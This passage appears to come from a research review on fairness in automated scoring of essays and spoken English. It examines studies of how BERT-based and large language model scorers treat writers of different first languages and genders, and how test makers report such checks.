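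But asking those listeners directly doesn't settle the matter. Hsieh (2013) interviewed undergraduates who had rated prospective teaching assistants from other countries. Many did not know the rating criteria, and some judged whether they would like the speaker as their own teaching assistant. Hsieh suggests that this may have made them harsher on accent, regardless of speaking ability. Students do need to understand their teachers, but wanting someone as a teacher is not a measure of that person's English.

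The same question arises in writing tests. Suppose writers from one L1 group more often save their main claim for the last paragraph, and raters who expect it in the first find their essays less persuasive. The lower scores are justified if the test measures whether people can write in the style that English-speaking universities expect, but if it measures how well they can build an argument in English, the raters are penalizing writers for following a different convention. An analyst who matches on the raters' scores has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the lower scores are justified.

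Test makers should therefore decide what counts as quality before they run the check, then find out whether raters follow that decision. *Validity, Fairness, and Technology-Based Assessment* (Lane, 2023) recommends having raters think aloud as they score responses from each relevant group. This can show, for example, that a rater lowered a score because of an accent despite understanding every word, but it won't reveal a bias the rater is unaware of.

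### Errors that concentrate on mid-quality answers

A check that compares answers of equal quality can also miss unfairness that arises because groups differ in the quality of their answers. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that language models agreed least with a human expert on partly correct answers. In their test sample, 152 high school students each answered two biology questions in Hebrew, and the expert checked each answer for ten elements of a good explanation.

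The researchers compared the expert's decisions with those of a second human expert, three large language models and a version of BERT trained on answers from 669 other students. The large language models received only instructions and ten scored examples for each element. The table shows on how many of the ten elements each scorer disagreed with the expert, on average, for answers in which the expert found none, six or all ten of the elements:

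| Scorer | Smoking: none | Smoking: six | Smoking: ten | Anemia: none | Anemia: six | Anemia: ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Trained BERT | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 2.78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.96 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 4.06 | 2.18 |

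The two GPT models were nearly perfect on complete answers but got between two and three elements wrong on answers that contained six of the ten. Partial answers allow two kinds of error, missing an element that is there and crediting one that isn't, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. If a model had a fixed chance of making each kind of error, its errors would rise or fall steadily as the number of elements went from zero to ten, with no peak in between.

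The second expert had much less trouble with partly correct answers, so those answers were not too ambiguous to score. But the two experts had already worked on the rubric together, which probably improved their agreement. Claude was the best of the three large models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anemia question, where it credited answers with elements they did not contain. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Newer models have since replaced all three, and two similar biology questions provide limited evidence about other subjects.

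Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not compare L1 or gender groups, but the pattern could affect such groups unequally. Suppose an engine gets an average of 2.5 elements wrong on mid-quality answers and 0.5 on all others, whoever wrote them. If 60% of one group's answers are mid-quality, the engine averages 1.7 errors per answer for that group. For a group with 30% mid-quality answers, it averages 1.1. A DRF check would not detect this difference, because the engine treats answers of equal quality the same way. The first group still gets less accurate scores, and its students may be the ones who would learn most from accurate feedback.

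The study combines errors in both directions, so it does not show whether partly correct answers get too much credit or too little. If the errors mostly went one way, they would also shift the averages of groups with many such answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting the engine score the answers it places at either end of the scale and sending the rest to people. This would direct human effort to the answers that need it most, provided the engine rarely scores a partly correct answer as complete or worthless.

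## What has been found for gender and first language in automated scoring

The meaning of a group difference in machine scores depends on what the researchers held equal. Some studies match test takers on other sections of the test, some match responses on human scores or broad bands of human scores, and some do no matching.

### Spoken English scored from transcripts

*Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot on one short speaking question for US students in grades 2 and 3 who were learning English. Google's software transcribed 9,505 answers, most a few seconds long, and BERT scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. The researchers then compared the question's difficulty and discrimination between boys and girls, and between Spanish speakers and six other home-language groups.

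None of the 14 tests was significant after a correction for multiple testing, and the human scores showed no significant DIF either. The difference in difficulty for Vietnamese speakers was close to significant, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018. The researchers based their thresholds on half the usual 5% level, and this difference would have been significant at the full 5%. DIF was also hard to detect on this question because 77% of the answers got the top score. The analysis left out 642 blank transcripts, some of which came from children who had whispered. If a recognizer misses one group's speech more often than another's, leaving out the blanks hides that difference.

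In the larger 2023 study by Kwako and colleagues, described in the last section, the average L1 difference in grades 9 to 12 was about 0.2 standard deviations, and scoring with BERT increased it by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). This small increase may not be bias. If BERT's scores had a standard deviation 11% smaller than the human scores because they contained less random error, the same gap in score points would account for the whole increase.

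Longer answers showed more DIF. Among the older students, the average L1 difference was 0.18 standard deviations larger on the longest question than on the shortest, and the gender difference was 0.08 larger. BERT scoring did not significantly strengthen either pattern. The pilot used a single short question, so it was likely to miss most of the DIF on a full speaking test. Overall, gender DIF was weak in both age groups, whether people or BERT did the scoring.

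In a sample of the older students' recordings, Amazon's transcription software got 26% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers and 9% for Arabic speakers, but BERT's scores did not differ significantly from the human scores for either group. BERT was trained on transcripts with the same kinds of errors, which may have made it less sensitive to some of them.

### Eleven first languages and one essay scorer

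John Maurice Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed results by first language. Gayed tested Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight language model from Google, after training a small set of added weights on 480 TOEFL essays and their human scores. The model received the TOEFL rubric, the topic and the essay, and output only a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

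He then ran it on TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007. Speakers of each of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays, on eight topics that the training essays did not cover. ETS raters had scored the essays in half points, but the public collection gives only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as ETS did and was two bands off on only two essays. Its accuracy hardly varied between topics.

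Gayed compared essays within the same ETS band and found that scores varied by first language. German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers scored higher than Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. The order of the languages was nearly the same in all three bands, so the difference is not random error.

The offset in the table is how far a group's essays scored above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations:

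| L1 | Rated low by ETS | Rated high by ETS | Offset within bands | Essays in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1% | 61% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 6% | 42% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 3% | 58% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 7% | 42% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 8% | 36% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 15% | 28% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 9% | 32% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 9% | 25% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 27% | 18% | −0.24 | 30 |
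| Japanese | 21% | 17% | −0.34 | 50 |
| Korean | 15% | 23% | −0.34 | 56 |

Offsets of this size change the band an essay receives. Of the essays that ETS rated high, the model moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' down to medium, but only 14% of the German speakers'. Of the essays rated low, it moved up about half of the European speakers' and about a third of the East Asian speakers'. These differences are not visible in the overall agreement rates, which were 79% for Japanese speakers and 77% for German speakers, because the model's errors reduced accuracy in different bands for the two groups.

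Gayed checked whether the model favored speakers of the languages most common in its training essays and found that it did not. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays but had opposite offsets, and Chinese speakers had written the most but scored below average. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which is not statistically significant.

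The training data could still be part of the explanation. What the model learned about Korean speakers depends on the scores of their 56 essays as well as on how many there were. If most of those scores were low, the model could have learned to associate features of Korean speakers' English with poor writing.

### Coarse bands or a biased engine

Gayed offers two explanations for the offsets. Both could be true, and he says that his data cannot separate them. One is that the bands are too coarse. An essay in the high band can be a 4 or a 5, and if German speakers' high essays include more 5s, an accurate engine should score them higher. The other is that the model responds to features such as sentence structure or typical errors in a way the rubric does not intend, which would be DRF.

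In the published figures, the offsets closely follow the groups' average human ratings. The correlation between a group's average band and its offset is 0.91, with low, medium and high counted as 1, 2 and 3. Geography predicts the offsets less well, since Hindi speakers have the third-highest offset and Italian speakers have almost none.

Coarse bands would produce such a pattern, because a stronger group tends to sit higher within each band. Random error in the human ratings would add a false gap in the same direction. The band percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this explains. If scores within each language are normally distributed and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a fair engine would show these gaps between European and East Asian speakers:

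| ETS band | Expected gap with a fair engine | Gap that Gayed found |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.23 | 0.30 |

By this estimate, coarse bands and rating error explain most of the gap in the high band and half or less of it in the other two. Even if reliability were only 0.6, the expected gaps in the low and medium bands would be 0.15 and 0.23, smaller than the gaps Gayed found.

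Comparing Italian and Chinese speakers also suggests that coarse bands don't fully explain the offsets. ETS raters gave the two groups similar ratings, with the Chinese speakers slightly ahead on average. Yet the Chinese speakers' offset is 0.22 standard deviations lower than the Italian speakers', about five times the standard error of the difference.

The model may have learned to use signs of a writer's L1 as a clue to quality. That would also explain why the offsets follow the group averages. It could make the scores more accurate overall, because the clue would be right more often than not, but it would be unfair to a Japanese speaker who writes unusually well.

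The original half-point scores would help settle the question because researchers could then compare essays that ETS scored exactly 4, for example. Gayed also suggests having a sample of essays rated again. Several raters could score 100 high-band essays by German speakers and 100 by Japanese speakers on the full scale. If the raters found as large a gap in favor of the German speakers as the model did, the model would be detecting a real difference. A much smaller gap would mean the model was biased relative to the raters.

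Gayed compares his results with a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL11 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. According to Gayed, the model gave all four groups higher scores on average than the human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. An SMD does not control for essay quality, but that strengthens the result here, because the German speakers were a strong group and shrinkage toward the average should have lowered their SMD.

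Gayed takes the agreement between two models as a sign that the cause lies in the writing, not in either model. That is plausible, but both studies relied on the same ETS ratings. If the raters in 2006 and 2007 were a little strict with German speakers, both models would appear to score those speakers too high. Liu, Qi and Lu also trained their model on essays from the same collection, topics and L1 groups as the test essays.

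### When a model can guess the writer's background

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether scoring bias is worse when a model can infer the writer's demographics from an essay. They used 5,592 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored each essay from 1 to 6, guessed the writer's gender, and guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It could answer "uncertain" instead of guessing.

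GPT-4o guessed the language background of 99% of the writers, and about 82% of those guesses were right. Always guessing "native" would have done better, with 92% right on average over the six essay topics. The model beat that rule only on the distance learning topic, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It guessed the gender of only 8% of the writers, but 92% of those guesses were right.

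In the study's regression of scoring errors, language background was significant on five of the six topics. The researchers call gender significant on one, where the difference was about 0.17 points for writers whose gender GPT-4o had not identified. The difference between native and non-native writers also depended on whether the model had identified their language background. With all topics combined, their average errors differed by 0.08 points when it had not and by 0.42 points when it had. Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring error for non-native writers grows when the model correctly identifies them.

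Combining the topics exaggerates the second figure, because two thirds of the non-native writers wrote about distance learning, the topic with the largest errors for native writers too. The gap for correctly identified writers was no more than 0.37 points on any single topic.

The distance learning essays also suggest a different explanation. The regression coefficients give the average error for each combination of the writer's actual background and GPT-4o's guess:

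| Writer's actual background | GPT-4o guessed "native" | GPT-4o guessed "non-native" |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Non-native | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The table counts the few "uncertain" answers, 0.2% of the total, as wrong guesses. Errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points larger for essays that read as non-native than for essays that read as native, whether or not the writer was a native speaker. Among essays that gave the same impression, errors differed by only 0.08 to 0.15 points between native and non-native writers, and were smaller for the non-native writers.

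So GPT-4o's scores seem to have depended on how an essay read rather than on who wrote it. This can still put non-native writers at a disadvantage if more of their essays read as non-native. But the regression doesn't control for essay quality, and essays that read as non-native may simply be weaker. Yang and colleagues also don't say whether a positive error means the score was too high or too low.

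A separate analysis controlled for the human score. Native-speaker status explained about 9% of the variation in scoring error among writers whose background GPT-4o had identified, but no significant share among the others. The same analysis found nothing significant for gender when all the topics were combined.

### A French certification test

The strongest evidence of fair treatment comes from the TCF, a French test used for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight engines built on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, using 27,683 essays that two people had rated. They checked for bias with the measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed, including the conditional score difference, and found none by gender or by the language that test takers used most in daily life.

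Wilkens and colleagues also tested the engines on 961 essays with 9 to 55 ratings each, and again found no bias. This is an unusually good check because so many ratings per essay allow little false gap, but it can't reveal a bias that the raters share. The sample is also small for a test whose takers reported 207 languages in 2024, so a bias against a less common language could easily go unnoticed.

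The main collection may have helped make the engines fair, because the researchers chose its essays to balance both proficiency levels and languages. If the levels were similar within each language, an engine could not learn to treat signs of a language as a clue to quality, as Gayed's engine may have done. Other developers who already have enough rated essays could try the same approach with little extra work.

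Wilkens and colleagues did find some first-language bias in the 791 essays on which the two raters were two levels apart, where language explained up to 11% of the variation in scoring error after controlling for the human score. This may be mostly noise. If the researchers tested each version of an engine on a different tenth of these essays, each test covered only about 79 essays, and eight language groups would explain about 9% of the variation by chance.

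One essay shows how bias could arise from something that has little to do with language skill. The writer typed "è" for "e" throughout. Human readers could follow the text easily, but the engine could not score it properly. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that a keyboard problem may have caused this. If a keyboard layout common in one country led to such errors, the engine would show DRF against speakers of that country's language.

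### US school essays

Two studies of US school essays report results by group without matching the essays on quality. In one of them, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, to score argumentative essays. On 10,402 test essays, the SMD was −0.02 overall, +0.12 for girls and −0.59 for English learners. When the model also received notes marking language errors and the parts of each argument, the SMD was +0.06 for girls and −0.54 for English learners.

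The published SMDs may partly measure impact instead of the engine's errors. If the SMD of −0.59 for English learners reflected only engine error, the engine would be scoring them about 0.6 points too low on a six-point scale. It would then have to score well over half of their essays too low, unless many of its errors were larger than one point. Yet it matched the human score exactly on 67% of all essays. The pattern across groups also closely resembles the differences in their average human scores, with Asian students high and English learners and students with disabilities low. Ormerod says that the bias results were higher than expected and that SMDs can be unreliable for small groups.

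In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) tested the effect of giving a scoring engine information about the writer's background. They trained two copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a collection of about 24,000 school essays. One received only the essay and its prompt. The other also received the student's gender, English learner status, race or ethnicity, disability status and economic background.

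The extra information made the engine less accurate, with weighted kappa falling from 0.73 to 0.66. It also made the differences by gender and English learner status statistically significant, which they had not been before. But they remained small:

| Group | Average human score | Error, essay only | Error, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 3.06 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Boys | 2.89 | +0.11 | +0.25 |
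| English learners | 2.51 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| Other students | 3.03 | +0.11 | +0.24 |

The gap between girls and boys grew from 0.01 to 0.02 points, and the gap between English learners and other students grew from 0.03 to 0.07. Because the lower-scoring group gained slightly more in both comparisons, an engine that pulls scores toward the average could produce both gaps without any DRF. Ch'ng and Chua see systematic bias in the second engine's errors, but the results for gender and English learner status show a loss of accuracy more clearly than they show bias.

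A more basic objection to giving an engine this information is that if changing "male" to "female" changes the score of an identical essay, the engine has DRF by definition, even if its average score for each group matches the human raters' average.

### What test makers publish

Test makers publish far more about how well their engines agree with human raters than about DRF. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compared machine and human scores for 2,394 people who took LanguageCert's academic writing test. The correlation was 0.87 on both tasks, and the scores differed enough to require a review for only about 1.5% of scripts. The report covers the first of three phases and has no results by gender or L1. LanguageCert plans to examine subgroups in the third phase.

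The first phase shows why that analysis will need to control for quality. On a scale from 0 to 32, human scores for the first task had a standard deviation of 6.2 and a maximum of 32, while machine scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 and a maximum of 28. Based on these figures, a group whose human average was five points above the overall average would lose more than a point under machine scoring, even if the engine had no DRF.

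Burstein and colleagues describe Duolingo's DRF check but not its results. The technical manual by Naismith and colleagues has a section on DIF but none with DRF in its title. Duolingo has published results by gender and language group for the pronunciation scorer, one part of its speaking engine.

ETS changed the TOEFL iBT in January 2026 and says it will update the new test's manual as evidence on fairness and other qualities develops. The study by Wilkens and colleagues reports fairness results for engines trained on essays from the TCF. A staff member of the test's maker, France Éducation international, co-wrote the study, and the organization now uses an engine alongside human raters.

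These checks would be much easier to judge if reports gave, for each group, the number of responses, the gap in score points among responses of equal quality, and the margin of error for that gap. Readers also need to know how many human ratings each response received, since this affects how large a false gap to expect.

### Gender compared with first language

Gender differences in machine scores are small in almost all of these studies. This evidence is fairly strong because each gender usually makes up about half of a sample, so even a small difference would show. First-language differences are larger, but they vary widely between studies and are harder to interpret.

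Part of the contrast between the gender and first-language findings comes from the checks themselves, which can show more bias by first language than by gender even when the engine is fair. If groups differed as much in writing as they do in overall scores on the Duolingo English Test, and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.8, a fair engine would show a false gap of about 0.01 standard deviations between women and men and almost 0.4 between German and Japanese speakers.

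Writing also gives an engine less information about gender than about first language. GPT-4o gave a guess about gender for only one writer in twelve, but about language background for almost all of them. An engine that can't detect a writer's gender can still have gender DRF, for example if it gives too high a score to a style that girls use more often, but it is less likely to pick up a bias against girls from its raters.

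This may not apply to engines that analyze recordings, because a voice usually reveals the speaker's gender. Eckes found signs that a few human raters treated men and women differently when scoring speaking, and an engine trained on such scores could learn to do the same. Kwako and colleagues' BERT models used only transcripts, so their results provide little evidence about this risk. Duolingo's pronunciation scorer does analyze recordings, and its developers found no gender difference in its scores among speakers with equal human ratings, but this is only one scorer and it measures only pronunciation.
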